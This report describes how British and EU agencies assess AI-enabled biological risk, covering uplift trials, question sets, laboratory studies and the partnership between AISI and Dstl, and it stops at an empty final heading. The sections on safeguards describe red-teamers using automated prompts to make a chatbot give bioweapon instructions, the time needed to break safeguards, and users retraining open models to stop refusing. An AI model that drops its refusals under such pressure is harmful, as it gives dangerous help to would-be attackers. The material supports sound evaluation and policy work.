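# How health security agencies and AI safety bodies in Britain and the European Union work together on AI-enabled biological risk

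## The institutions and the risk they are meant to assess

AI-enabled biological risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence will make it easier for people to cause harm with a pathogen or toxin, whether deliberately or by accident. Six public bodies in Britain and the European Union are responsible for assessing this risk and preparing for it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the European Commission's AI Office deal with AI models. Four older bodies deal with biological threats: the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA), the Commission's Health Emergency Preparedness and Response Authority (HERA) and the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control (ECDC).

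The British government sees AI as both a help and a hazard. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), which announced a new non-profit body for defence against biological threats, credits AI with speeding up research and the search for vaccines and treatments. It also warns that more capable systems "could lower barriers to harmful activity". Also in October 2026, Ken McCallum, the head of the domestic security service MI5, listed AI's effect on bioweapons among the growing threats to the country, according to CNA's *AI could 'change the stakes' on bioweapons* (2026).

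### What a model can add

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Developers train general-purpose models on very broad data, so that one model can write software, draft a letter and explain an immunology paper.

Someone who sets out to do biological harm must complete many tasks, and failure at any of them can end the attempt. Much of the theory is published, but a beginner usually lacks the judgement that comes with training, such as knowing which of several papers to trust, what an odd result means and what to try next. A model that answers such questions correctly could replace part of that training. A confident wrong answer could also delay a novice by weeks, and text cannot supply materials or practical skill.

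*A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*, by the research organisation GovAI, argues that assessments have concentrated on misuse and that accidents deserve more attention. AI is increasing the amount of biological work and the number of people who attempt it, some of whom are hobbyists or work in poorly funded laboratories, at the margins of the usual safety rules. GovAI grants that laboratory accidents, though frequent, usually do less damage than the rarer cases of misuse. But the argument still matters for deciding which institution should monitor the risk, because careless amateurs are a more natural concern for a public health agency than for a body that looks for hostile users.

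The usual measure of a model's contribution is uplift, meaning how much better a person does a task with the model than with other resources, such as the internet alone. In the simplest test, researchers split volunteers into two groups, give one group the model and the other only a search engine, and set both the same task. For example, if 12 of 20 people succeed with the model and 7 of 20 succeed without it, the uplift is 60% minus 35%, or 25 percentage points. The comparison matters because a model that recites a textbook correctly may add nothing for a person who could have opened the textbook. Uplift also depends on who the volunteers are, since a model may help a student a great deal but add very little for a virologist.

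*Our Research Agenda*, from the AI Security Institute (AISI), describes studies of this kind. For cyberattacks, AISI plans to compare unskilled people who have AI models with others who have only the internet. For crime, it also takes into account what a person could already find on the dark web. The agenda describes no such studies for biology. It lists "dual-use science", meaning science that can serve good or harmful ends, as a risk area, with a note that the details of that work are left out.

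Developers use safeguards to try to keep people from getting dangerous help from a model. They train the model to refuse certain requests, filter questions and answers, and watch accounts for suspicious use. These safeguards can fail. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (New York Times, 2026) describes AISI staff bombarding a chatbot with automated prompts until it stopped refusing and gave instructions for a biological weapon. Assessors therefore have to find out separately what a model can do when it answers and how hard it is to make it answer. The difference is greatest for models that anyone can download, because users can retrain them to stop refusing and run them without the developer's filters. Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, said in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026) that the open distribution of increasingly capable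 models makes it impossible for a country to be an island.

Biological AI models are another kind of system, trained mainly on biological data such as protein or genome sequences. They typically produce a sequence, a structure or a prediction about one. Using them well generally requires knowing what to ask for and how to test the result in a laboratory, so they raise more concern about experts gaining new capabilities than about beginners getting help. The distinction affects policy, and *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a Harvard Kennedy School study, discusses the risks of general-purpose models separately from the governance of biological tools. The distinction is already becoming less clear, because a general-purpose model can operate a biological one on a user's behalf.

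Governments commonly group biological weapons with chemical, radiological and nuclear ones under the abbreviation CBRN. This suits defence and emergency planning, where the same teams often handle all four, but it can hide the fact that each hazard requires different expertise. Training in nuclear physics, for example, does not prepare someone to judge advice about a virus.

### The six bodies

AISI began as the Frontier AI Taskforce, a small team inside the British government. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced its successor, the AI Safety Institute, at a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The New York Times traces the idea to a meeting that year at which the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind told Sunak that AI's abilities were accelerating. The AI Security Institute's *Careers* page gives the official reason, which is that acting responsibly on AI requires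 technical expertise at the heart of government. An early recruitment notice, the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory's *Jobs at the AI Safety Institute*, describes the new body's task as testing frontier models, doing fundamental research and making its work "available to the world".

Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute at the Munich Security Conference in February 2025. According to the government release, which the trade body ADS reposted as *UK AI Security Institute established* (2025), the new name was meant to reflect a focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime. The institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle said in the release that the institute's work "won't change". The release also announced a partnership with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl)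 to assess the risks of frontier models, which probably mattered more for biology than the new name.

AISI is a research organisation inside government. The AI Security Institute's *About* page lists more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, and Narayan also spoke of over a hundred technical experts in October 2026. The New York Times reported roughly 100 employees in all, which is probably too low because AISI also has policy and operations teams. It is less clear which department AISI belongs to. In July, the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) announced that responsibility for AISI "will move" to the Cabinet Office from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, whose functions the government was sharing out among other departments. The Cabinet Office then announced a senior AISI appointment in September, in *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair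 of the AI Security Institute* (2026). But on 30 November AISI's website still named the old department on the page that carries *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), by AISI's two current directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, though that page may simply be out of date.

Dstl is the Ministry of Defence's science organisation. The ministry formed it in 2001 to keep the more sensitive research in government when the larger part of its previous research agency became a company. Dstl's chemical and biological scientists work at Porton Down in Wiltshire, where British military research on chemical weapons began in 1916. They study dangerous agents to detect them and protect people against them. This gives them practical knowledge of where attempts to make a weapon tend to go wrong, little of which is public.

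The government created UKHSA in 2021, during the COVID-19 pandemic, by joining the health protection work of Public Health England to the national testing and contact-tracing service. It is an executive agency of the Department of Health and Social Care, so it runs its own operations under a chief executive, while the department sponsors it and sets its priorities in an annual letter (UKHSA, 2026). Its remit covers infectious disease as well as chemical, radiological and environmental hazards (UKHSA, 2025), so it deals with how most CBRN hazards affect the people exposed to them. UKHSA specialises in outbreaks. It knows which infections are circulating, how to diagnose them, and how an unusual cluster of cases differs from an ordinary one. The chair's report in UKHSA's *Annual Report and Accounts 2024-25* describes continued high activity across disease outbreaks and other incidents that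 year, the agency's third full one.

The European Commission set up the AI Office in early 2024 to put the AI Act, the Union's law on artificial intelligence, into practice. The office is part of the Commission and has more than 125 staff in six units, according to the Commission's *European AI Office* page. One unit deals with AI safety and another with AI in health and life science. The office must also promote AI, which AISI's testers do not have to do. It is the only body discussed here with legal powers. It can evaluate general-purpose models, request information and corrective measures from their providers, and impose sanctions.

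The Commission created HERA in 2021, after COVID-19 had exposed how poorly Europe was prepared to develop and buy medical countermeasures (vaccines, treatments, diagnostics and protective equipment). HERA is a Commission department and specialises in supply, meaning which countermeasures exist, who can make them and how quickly. The EU set up ECDC under a 2004 law, passed after the SARS outbreak, and the agency began work in Stockholm in 2005. ECDC is legally separate from the Commission. It collects surveillance data from national health authorities and assesses what new disease threats mean for Europe.

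| Body | Created | Kind of body | What it knows best | Authority over AI models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | 2023 | Research institute inside the British government | What frontier models can do, and how their safeguards fail | None; it tests by agreement with developers |
| Dstl | 2001 | Defence laboratory | Biological and chemical weapons, and protection against them | None |
| UKHSA | 2021 | Executive agency | Outbreaks, diagnosis and public health response in Britain | None |
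| AI Office | 2024 | Part of the European Commission | The AI Act and the evidence that providers must supply | Can evaluate models, request information and impose sanctions |
| HERA | 2021 | Commission department | Development and supply of medical countermeasures | None |
| ECDC | 2004 | EU agency | Disease surveillance and threat assessment across Europe | None |

### Models on one side, pathogens on the other

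The two bodies that can examine frontier models developed around computer science and, in the AI Office's case, law. AISI has hired some biologists and tests leading models before their release, but The New York Times reports that it has no regulatory power and that developers do not tell its researchers how they train their models. The AI Office has regulatory power, and the European Commission lists its staff as technology specialists, lawyers, policy specialists, economists and administrative assistants. Some of the technology specialists may well be biologists, but neither body is a pathogen laboratory, and some questions can be answered only in a laboratory.

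The four bodies that know about pathogens, by contrast, lack power over AI developers. A microbiologist at UKHSA or ECDC who suspected that a chatbot was giving dangerous help could raise the alarm, but neither agency could order the developer to hand over the model or change it, and nor could Dstl or HERA.

Health security agencies and AI safety bodies need each other because assessing even a single answer from a model takes expertise in both computing and biology. A computer scientist can tell that a safeguard failed, but it takes someone with laboratory experience to say whether the answer was correct, whether it was already in textbooks, and whether it removes an obstacle that used to stop people. Even good answers to those questions are not enough to estimate real-world risk. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (2026), by Stephen Turner, a researcher who has spent about 15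 years in and around biodefence, examines how far the usual tests of models are from such an estimate. An assessor would also have to know something about likely attackers and about how quickly a health service would notice an attack, which would require other specialists.

Secrecy makes the exchange harder than it would be in most fields. A good set of test questions on dangerous biology reveals which knowledge matters, and a published report that a certain model answered them well would help a malicious reader choose which model to use. A defence scientist who explains why an answer is wrong may reveal the right one. AISI has moved some way from its early promise to make its work available to the world, and states in its research agenda that the work is too sensitive for it to publish its full methods and objectives. Developers also keep details of their models confidential for commercial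 reasons.

The caution is reasonable, but it makes preparation harder for the people who would have to deal with an outbreak. A health agency can prepare for a threat only if someone who knows about it is allowed to share that knowledge and someone at the agency is cleared to receive it. The New York Times agreed not to name the chatbot whose safeguards AISI's testers got past. It also reported that AISI shares much of its research only with certain government agencies and companies, but it did not name the agencies.

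## How frontier models are tested for biological capability, and what the tests have found

AISI keeps its test questions secret but has published enough about its methods to show how an assessment works. Written tests are cheap enough to run on every important new model, but laboratory studies can take months, so researchers run few of them. Both methods require biologists, though for different reasons.

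### Deciding what to test

Assessors begin with a threat model, an account of who might try to cause harm, what training and equipment they would have, and which steps would probably stop them. If the main concern is a beginner working alone, assessors should test whether an AI model can guide someone who does not know what to ask. If the concern is a trained biologist, they need to ask the model about problems the biologist could not solve unaided.

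AI researchers cannot write a threat model alone, because they do not know which laboratory steps are difficult. A procedure described in one line of a paper may take a student months to learn, and one that sounds difficult may be available as a cheap kit. A threat model also requires knowledge of attackers, which most biologists lack. AISI argued in October 2024 that government evaluators have an advantage here because they have the expertise to use national security information in their tests.

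There is little public evidence about how people misuse models. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported five cases between December 2025 and August 2026 in which people used Claude for biological work with potential weapons applications, according to EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026). The company did not claim that these users meant harm. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models for biological risk, assessed a group of OpenAI models in 2026 and was particularly concerned about the help they could give to experts planning something sophisticated. Most published studies with volunteers, however, involve novices.

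### Written tests

The quickest test is a set of several hundred questions. AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations*, from February 2024, describes such sets as potentially "broad but shallow", useful for a first indication of what a model knows and where to look more closely. A computer can easily mark multiple-choice questions. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen explain in *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI* that open-ended questions are harder to mark but give a fuller picture.

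Biologists write the questions and marking guides, and other biologists sit the test so that their scores can be compared with the models'. Questions about things that go wrong in a laboratory are more useful than questions copied from a textbook, and even specialists find them hard. On one set of virology problems, expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, according to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. A model can therefore outscore experts and still get most of the answers wrong.

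In its first results, published in May 2024, AISI found that models could answer more than 600 private chemistry and biology questions about as well as people with PhD-level training (AISI, 2024). The experts were allowed to search the web, according to Data Phoenix's *AISI finds leading LLMs are still vulnerable to jailbreaking*.

The main source of later results is AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, which covers models released up to October of that year. By then AISI was using separate biology and chemistry sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each. Experts with PhDs or equivalent professional experience scored 38% on the biology set, and the best models scored up to 60% more, or about 61%. The gap was wider on questions about rescuing a failed experiment, where the experts scored 44% and the best models almost 90% more, or about 83%. Questions that included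 images, such as a photograph of a contaminated dish, were difficult for models for longer, and a model first beat the experts on them in mid-2025.

Short questions do not show whether a model can guide someone through a whole experiment, so AISI also uses planning tasks. *Long-Form Tasks*, by Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink, explains the method with a harmless example. The model has to write instructions for making a petunia resistant to a weedkiller without letting the new gene spread to other plants. A good plan puts the gene into the chloroplasts, where photosynthesis takes place, because pollen does not usually carry them. A marker who knew no plant biology could easily give a high score to a fluent answer that missed this.

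Specialists write a scheme for marking each plan from 0 to 10. A score below 5 means the plan lacks something essential and would fail. An AI grader marks each plan ten times, AISI takes the median, and two human experts check a random sample of the plans that passed. In the petunia task, the experts marked down more than 70% of a small sample, often because the AI grader had accepted plans that were too vague about one component. The grader had passed 86% of the best model's plans. If the experts had marked down the same share of those, about a quarter of that model's plans would have passed.

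Pencharz and colleagues report that the AI grader's marks correlated strongly with experts' marks, but only after several rounds of revision. Little of that work can be reused for a new task in another field, so AISI needs specialists each time it writes one, some of whom come from other public bodies.

Models first produced feasible plans for the more sensitive tasks in late 2024, and AISI confirmed in a laboratory that some of them worked. AISI also tested how well people could plan viral recovery, which means producing a virus from its genetic material. The odds of writing a feasible plan were 4.7 times as high for non-experts who used frontier models as for people who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

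Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reported this 4.7-fold increase in odds as making success "almost five times more likely", which is a common misreading. Odds are the number of people who succeed divided by the number who fail. Suppose that 20 out of 100 people with only the internet wrote a feasible plan. Their odds would be 20 to 80, or 0.25. Multiplying by 4.7 gives odds of about 1.18, which corresponds to 54 successes in 100, or 2.7 times as many. AISI did not give the two success rates alongside the odds, so the real ratio could be higher or lower. The effect is still large, but participants only had to write a plan, not carry it out.

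Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found a similarly large effect on biology problems that people can solve at a computer. Across eight sets of tasks, novices with access to models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets that had expert scores. The models often did better alone than with novices using them, so the novices were evidently not using the models' full capability.

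Models did less well at designing plasmids, the small rings of DNA that biologists use to carry genes into cells. AISI gave the models a web search tool and biology software. The models could find the necessary sequences in online databases even with general instructions, but they struggled to complete a design, for example because they joined sequences in the wrong order. AISI still thought that help from a model might shorten the work from weeks to days. EconoTimes repeated the plasmid finding in October 2026, when it covered a warning from the head of MI5, but the finding dates from December 2025 and describes models that are now more than a year old.

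AISI had not listed a second Trends Report by 17 November 2026. Its list for that year includes two chemistry and biology posts, both dated 26 October and both about specialised tools. *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) tests whether general models can recreate such tools, and *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) tests whether developers can make them safer by leaving out some of the training data. The companies and governments that receive AISI's findings directly may well have newer results on frontier models, but a public health scientist without that access has to rely on the figures from 2025.

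### Novices in a laboratory

Pencharz and colleagues call uplift studies with human volunteers the gold standard, because they measure directly whether a model helps someone complete a task. These studies are also slow and expensive. For a study in a real laboratory, biologists have to find a harmless task that is about as difficult as the dangerous one, keep beginners safe while they attempt it, and measure what they produce, none of which an AI team without a laboratory could do.

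A study also needs enough volunteers. In the earlier example of an uplift calculation, 12 of 20 people succeeded with a model and 7 of 20 succeeded without it, an uplift of 25 percentage points. With groups this small, luck could account for much of the difference. The usual measure of that uncertainty is the standard error, which for these figures is

√(0.60 × 0.40 / 20 + 0.35 × 0.65 / 20) ≈ 0.15, or 15 percentage points.

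An approximate 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side of the result, so here it runs from −5 to +55 points. The result is therefore compatible with the model slightly hindering people or helping them a great deal. With ten times as many volunteers, 200 in each group, and the same success rates, the interval would be about a third as wide, roughly 15 to 35 points, and the researchers could be confident that the model helped.

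*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran it over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience. Researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with certain safety filters switched off, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Each person worked alone, without instructions, on five tasks that together resembled producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one that laboratories use to carry genes. Those judging the results did not know who had used a model.

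The main measure was completion of three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with models completed all three (5.2%), compared with five people without them (6.6%), a difference far too small to be statistically significant. People with models did better at growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3% of the others, but this difference also fell just short of statistical significance. They also succeeded about six days sooner on average. Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all the tasks and estimated that a model would make success at a typical task 1.4 times as common. The range of uncertainty ran from 0.74, which would mean that the model made success less common, to 2.62.

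The trial was large for its field, but it had too few participants for such low success rates. The researchers had planned for about 19% of people without a model and 40% of those with one to complete the core tasks. So few people in either group did so that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most beginners into competent virologists in eight weeks, but it could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

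AISI gives a more worrying account of its own laboratory studies. It reported in December 2025 that novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" with a model, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. It gave no success rates and no comparison with people who had only the internet, so readers cannot calculate an uplift. The link between heavier use and success is also weak evidence that the model was responsible, because a determined volunteer would probably ask more questions and work harder. In the Active Site trial, people who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells.

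### Testing safeguards

A model's ability matters less if its safeguards reliably stop it from helping with harmful requests. AISI's testers try to break these safeguards and record how much expert time it takes to find an attack that works for many different harmful requests. By December 2025, AISI had found such an attack for every system it had tested. In its published comparison of two leading systems released six months apart, breaking the safeguards against biological misuse took 10 minutes of expert time for the earlier system and more than seven hours for the later one.

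This is progress, though only in some companies' models. AISI attributes most of the variation to how much effort a company puts into its defences, and it found almost no relationship between a model's ability and its resistance to attack. Expert time may also become a less useful measure, because in February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that could break the best-defended systems.

Security specialists can do most of this work, but they need biologists to check the answers and help decide what the safeguards should block. A vaccine researcher, for example, may have good reason to ask much the same question as an attacker. Scale AI, one of the organisations behind the study by Zhang and colleagues, reported that ordinary refusals did not seem to keep the novices from most of the relevant information.

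### The dispute over hands-on skill

Models appear to help novices a great deal in written tests but only a little in the Active Site trial. The way people use models may partly explain the difference. Hong and colleagues point out that experts write the questions in most tests, using the correct technical terms. A beginner may not know what to ask, and may not notice when an answer is wrong. Trial participants with access to models considered them less useful in the eighth week than in the second. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

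The popularity of videos fits the argument that a good deal of biology depends on tacit knowledge, which is skill that people learn through practice and find hard to put into words. An experienced scientist can often see that cells are unhealthy without being able to explain exactly how they can tell. If this is the main obstacle, improving written advice will not remove it, and high scores in written tests will keep making the danger look greater than it is.

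Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, reject that reassurance. They write for SecureBio and draw on its scientists' combined laboratory experience of about 60 years. In their view, the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is a poor safeguard for a country's security. The Active Site trial gives them some support. More than half of the people without a model taught themselves to grow human cells, which the researchers had expected to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor. Five people completed all the core tasks without AI. But the trial also provides evidence against their view, since beginners found assembling DNA and producing the virus much harder than the experts had predicted.

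A reanalysis of the trial offers a different reason for the poor results, which is that the models often gave bad advice. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the conversations and laboratory notebooks of the 77 people who had access to models, concentrating on the DNA assembly task. Before the hands-on work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA and a suitable method, which they could do entirely at a computer. The original analysis had counted 56 of the 60 people who ordered materials as having ordered the right ones, but the notebooks showed that many of them had also ordered extra pieces and then used the wrong ones.

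By the new count, 33 people used the right pieces, 29 of those also used the right method, and 12 succeeded. Of the 48 people who ordered materials and failed, 31 had a design that could not have worked, regardless of their practical skill. Among the 29 with a workable design, 41% succeeded. That figure probably overstates how well beginners in general would do, because people who made good choices at the computer may also have been more careful at the bench. Even so, it is hard to reconcile with the idea that practical skill was the only serious barrier.

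This matters because developers can correct bad advice much faster than people can acquire laboratory skill. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and that they handle poorly worded questions better. They reasonably expect future trials to find more uplift, but only a trial with newer models can confirm this, since people who get past the design stage may still fail at the laboratory work. Laboratory robots could also reduce the need for manual skill. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* reports that models can write working instructions for a liquid-handling robot, although a novice would still need access to one.

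The trial was not designed to measure access to materials. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of supplies, whereas someone acting alone would have to find both without attracting attention. The participants also did not have to join the separate tasks into one continuous project. These conditions made the trial easier than a real attempt, but it was harder in other respects, because a determined person could take longer than eight weeks, ask other people for help and use the models of late 2026. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could make possible.

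## How the AI Security Institute, Dstl and UKHSA share biological expertise

AISI gets the biological knowledge for its tests from a partnership with Dstl, biologists it hires, work with the security agencies and paid outside contractors. Ministers have announced the Dstl partnership but have not published its terms. They do not appear to have announced a similar arrangement with UKHSA, which would have to deal with an outbreak.

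### The partnership with Dstl

In February 2025, Peter Kyle announced in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference* that AISI would work with Dstl to assess "the dual-use scientific capabilities of frontier AI". He presented this as a response to risks that needed immediate action. The UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, gave the broader purpose of assessing the risks of frontier AI. Ten days later, in a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that AISI's experts "collaborate closely" with Dstl. His change from the future to the present tense may mean that the work had begun before he announced it. A written ministerial statement published on the UK Parliament website that February also said the two would be partners.

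None of these documents explains how the partnership works in practice. Dstl's scientists might write test questions, check a model's answers, repeat an experiment in their own laboratories or give AISI advice on request. The government does not appear to have published an agreement between the two bodies or a joint scientific paper by them. The UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast moving AI security risks* gives slightly more detail about AISI's partnership with its Australian counterpart, announcing a memorandum of understanding with that body that opens the way to staff exchanges.

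Other official statements add little. The UK government's *UK Biological Security Strategy Implementation Report* (2025) says the government has "a standing capability" to evaluate how AI could assist chemical and biological misuse, and refers readers to AISI's website. Narayan's parliamentary answer on AI and weapons of mass destruction, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), cites existing laws on chemical and biological incidents and AISI's work with AI companies. Sims reports in the trade press that Dstl and AISI are both partners in the Laboratory for AI Security Research, but that laboratory works on cyber resilience, so their membership is not evidence that they share biological knowledge.

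The AI Now Institute's *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* interprets the partnership as a sign that the government is turning towards using frontier AI in defence. Kyle's speech and letter describe assessing models, which is a different activity, but the partnership's terms have not been published, so outsiders cannot tell whether it is limited to assessment.

### Biologists and security clearance

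AISI's chemical and biological team includes virologists, bacteriologists and specialists in biosecurity policy, according to two job adverts that closed on 6 September 2026. In *Research Scientist (Virologist), Chem-Bio*, AISI seeks someone who can distinguish scientifically meaningful answers from "merely plausible-sounding" ones, which its AI grader sometimes failed to do in the petunia task. In *Research Scientist (Biological Models), Chem-Bio*, it seeks a machine-learning researcher to study specialised biological models, with help from outside laboratories if necessary.

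In both adverts, AISI lists experience at Dstl, the Ministry of Defence, the Department of Health and Social Care or UKHSA as desirable. The same list includes universities, biotech companies and AI developers, so it does not show that AISI has hired anyone from these government bodies or that the organisations work together. The New York Times reported in May 2026 that AISI's staff included weapons inspectors and public health researchers. Some of them may well have worked at Dstl or UKHSA, but the newspaper did not name their former employers.

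The adverts mention secondments, which are temporary loans of staff between organisations, only in a note that benefits may differ for people who join that way. AISI is therefore open to secondments, but it does not say whether any of its staff are on loan from Dstl or UKHSA. A virologist who leaves UKHSA for AISI brings experience and contacts, but loses access to the agency's latest data and can no longer speak for it. A secondee is more likely to keep both, and will eventually take knowledge of AI back to the agency.

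Recruits to both posts must pass a Security Check and then Developed Vetting, a more intrusive inquiry for people who need regular access to the most secret material. Candidates should normally have lived in Britain for five years for the Security Check and about ten for Developed Vetting. A biologist with this clearance can use a classified assessment of a weapons threat when designing a test, if the assessment's owner agrees to share it. The residence rules exclude many capable virologists who arrived in Britain more recently.

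The security agencies can add knowledge of attackers, which few virologists have. The New York Times reported that AISI works with them to identify and prepare for new threats. Adam Beaumont, AISI's interim director at the time, had been a senior AI official at GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. AISI expects its chemical and biological team to work more closely with the security services over the next year than it ever has. The government names the National Cyber Security Centre as AISI's source of outside expertise on cyberattacks, but has not said which agencies help with biology.

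### Contractors

AISI also buys in biological work. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), its parent department at the time, published notices of four such contracts, awarded between January 2024 and February 2025 and worth about £1.8 million in total.

The earliest notice, from DSIT (2024), records £235,084 for FutureHouse, a San Francisco research organisation, to provide biology tests in which models can use tools. The consultancy Deloitte won a £400,000 contract to develop automated chemistry and biology tests, according to DSIT's *AI Safety Institute* (2024). It then won another, worth £950,000, to write questions and marking schemes and to supply experts to sit the tests and grade answers, according to DSIT's *AISI ChemBio* (2025). DSIT expected about 9% of the larger contract (some £85,500) to go to subcontractors for laboratory studies.

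The fourth contract paid a company owned by Imperial College London £210,281 for a randomised trial. DSIT's *Human Uplift Studies* (2024) describes a design in which people with varying knowledge of biology attempt a laboratory task with help from an internet search, a model or a human expert. The comparison with a human expert can show how close a model comes to replacing a tutor, which the Active Site trial did not measure. In a later notice, DSIT (2025) sought a supplier of volunteers for about 20 uplift studies, though these may not all concern biology.

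Outside specialists therefore do much of the routine work, under detailed guidance from AISI. The original tender for Deloitte's larger contract, DSIT's *AISI Chem/Bio LLM Evaluations* (2024), states that all of AISI's biological evaluation research would use "peaceful applications of biology". This makes the work safer and allows ordinary university laboratories to take part. But someone still has to judge whether a harmless task is a good substitute for a dangerous one, and a civilian contractor may never have worked with the dangerous one. Dstl is well placed to make that judgement, and this may be its most useful contribution to AISI, although no public document confirms that Dstl plays this role.

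### What Dstl brings

Dstl has high-containment laboratories, which use sealed rooms, filtered air and strict working procedures to protect staff and the public. Its scientists can therefore examine questions that a trial with harmless organisms leaves open, such as whether a pathogen behaves as a model predicts.

Dstl also leads the UK Microbial Forensics Consortium, a network of laboratories that tries to establish where a microbe came from and whether someone grew or altered it in a laboratory. The UK government's *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026), a July progress report on a 2023 strategy, describes the consortium's recent work. All its laboratories now have the same first analysis tool, as well as draft guidance on how to raise an alert and preserve evidence so that it could stand up in an investigation. Research worth £1.5 million has produced new ways to find anomalies in genome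 data and better ways to tell whether an organism was grown in a laboratory.

The consortium has also completed its first exercise in detecting genetic engineering, with help from the Public Health Agency of Canada. The exercise took place entirely on computers. In exercises of this kind, laboratories typically receive genome sequences, some of them deliberately altered, and must find the alterations. This is difficult because microbes mutate and exchange genes naturally, so an unusual stretch of DNA is not proof of engineering. The government called the exercise "baselining", which suggests that it was meant to measure current performance for comparison with later results. The progress report gives no scores, and the consortium does not expect to declare even an initial operating capability until 2027.

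This expertise could be useful to AISI. AISI tests whether a model could help someone make or alter a pathogen, and the consortium would have to work out afterwards whether someone had done so. If AISI found that models were suggesting a new kind of alteration, the consortium could check whether its tools would detect it. The progress report does not describe any such exchange, but it notes that the government cannot disclose some of its work on biological security.

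### What UKHSA brings

UKHSA learns about outbreaks by managing them. After cases of Andes hantavirus on a cruise ship in the South Atlantic in April 2026, it led a response with the armed forces, the NHS and several government departments. The response included a mobile laboratory on Saint Helena, contact tracing, and a parachute drop of medical help onto the remote island of Tristan da Cunha. Health protection is largely devolved (UKHSA, 2025), so most of the agency's work covers only England, but it has some UK-wide responsibilities.

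UKHSA is also expanding its work in pathogen genomics. In metagenomics, scientists sequence all the genetic material in a sample instead of testing for one suspected microbe, so they may find a pathogen that nobody thought to look for, including an engineered one. Eight large NHS hospital sites now send metagenomic data to a national platform led by UKHSA. Between October 2025 and March 2026, the platform detected microbes suspected of causing disease in more than 90% of about 900 samples. A related project at 18 NHS sites diagnoses severe respiratory infections in an average of seven hours, compared with two to three days for standard tests. A new laboratory for ordinary mass testing should be able to process 13,000 samples in eight hours once it is fully ready.

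Specialists with this experience could help AISI estimate whether routine tests were likely to detect an unusual pathogen, how many people might catch it before doctors recognised it, and whether existing treatments would probably work. A model that helps someone produce a virus that hospitals would identify within hours is dangerous, but it presents a different problem from a model that helps produce a pathogen their tests would miss.

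UKHSA also uses biological AI tools. The UK government reports that the agency has set up tools to examine drug resistance in tuberculosis and to predict the risk that strains of avian influenza will jump from birds to people. Staff who compare such predictions with real cases learn how far to trust them. AISI needs similar judgement for its new work on biological models, where it must determine whether computational results hold up in a laboratory.

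UKHSA's publicly documented work on AI focuses more on defending against disease than on testing frontier models. A government competition for AI research on diagnostics, treatments and vaccines would probably concentrate on UKHSA's priority pathogens, according to the UK government's *Biosecurity Frontiers Competition Slides* (2026). The new AI Biosecurity Lab will also work with UKHSA and the animal health agency, according to the Chinese science news site 科学网 in *英国宣布设立AI生物安全实验室* (2026). AISI's announcements about Dstl contain no comparable commitment to work with UKHSA. The government's July list of departments and agencies with a role in biosurveillance includes Dstl and UKHSA but not AISI.

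The table separates what the public record establishes from what it only suggests.

| Relationship | Documented | Inferred | Not public |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI and Dstl | They work together to assess dual-use capabilities | Dstl advises on which tasks matter and checks some sensitive results | The terms, the number of staff and any use of Dstl's laboratories |
| AISI and UKHSA | AISI values experience at UKHSA when it recruits | Some AISI staff have contacts there and ask for advice | Whether any agreement, secondment or regular sharing of results exists |
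| AISI and the security agencies | They work together, and AISI requires high clearance for some biology posts | Intelligence about attackers influences some tests | Which agencies help with biology, and how |
| AISI and its contractors | The companies, prices and general tasks | Outside specialists write and mark many of the less sensitive questions | Most of the specialists' names and the content of the tests |
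| Dstl and UKHSA | Both have a role in national biosurveillance | They consult each other about suspected attacks | Whether they discuss the results of AI tests |

### Secrecy and a published division of labour

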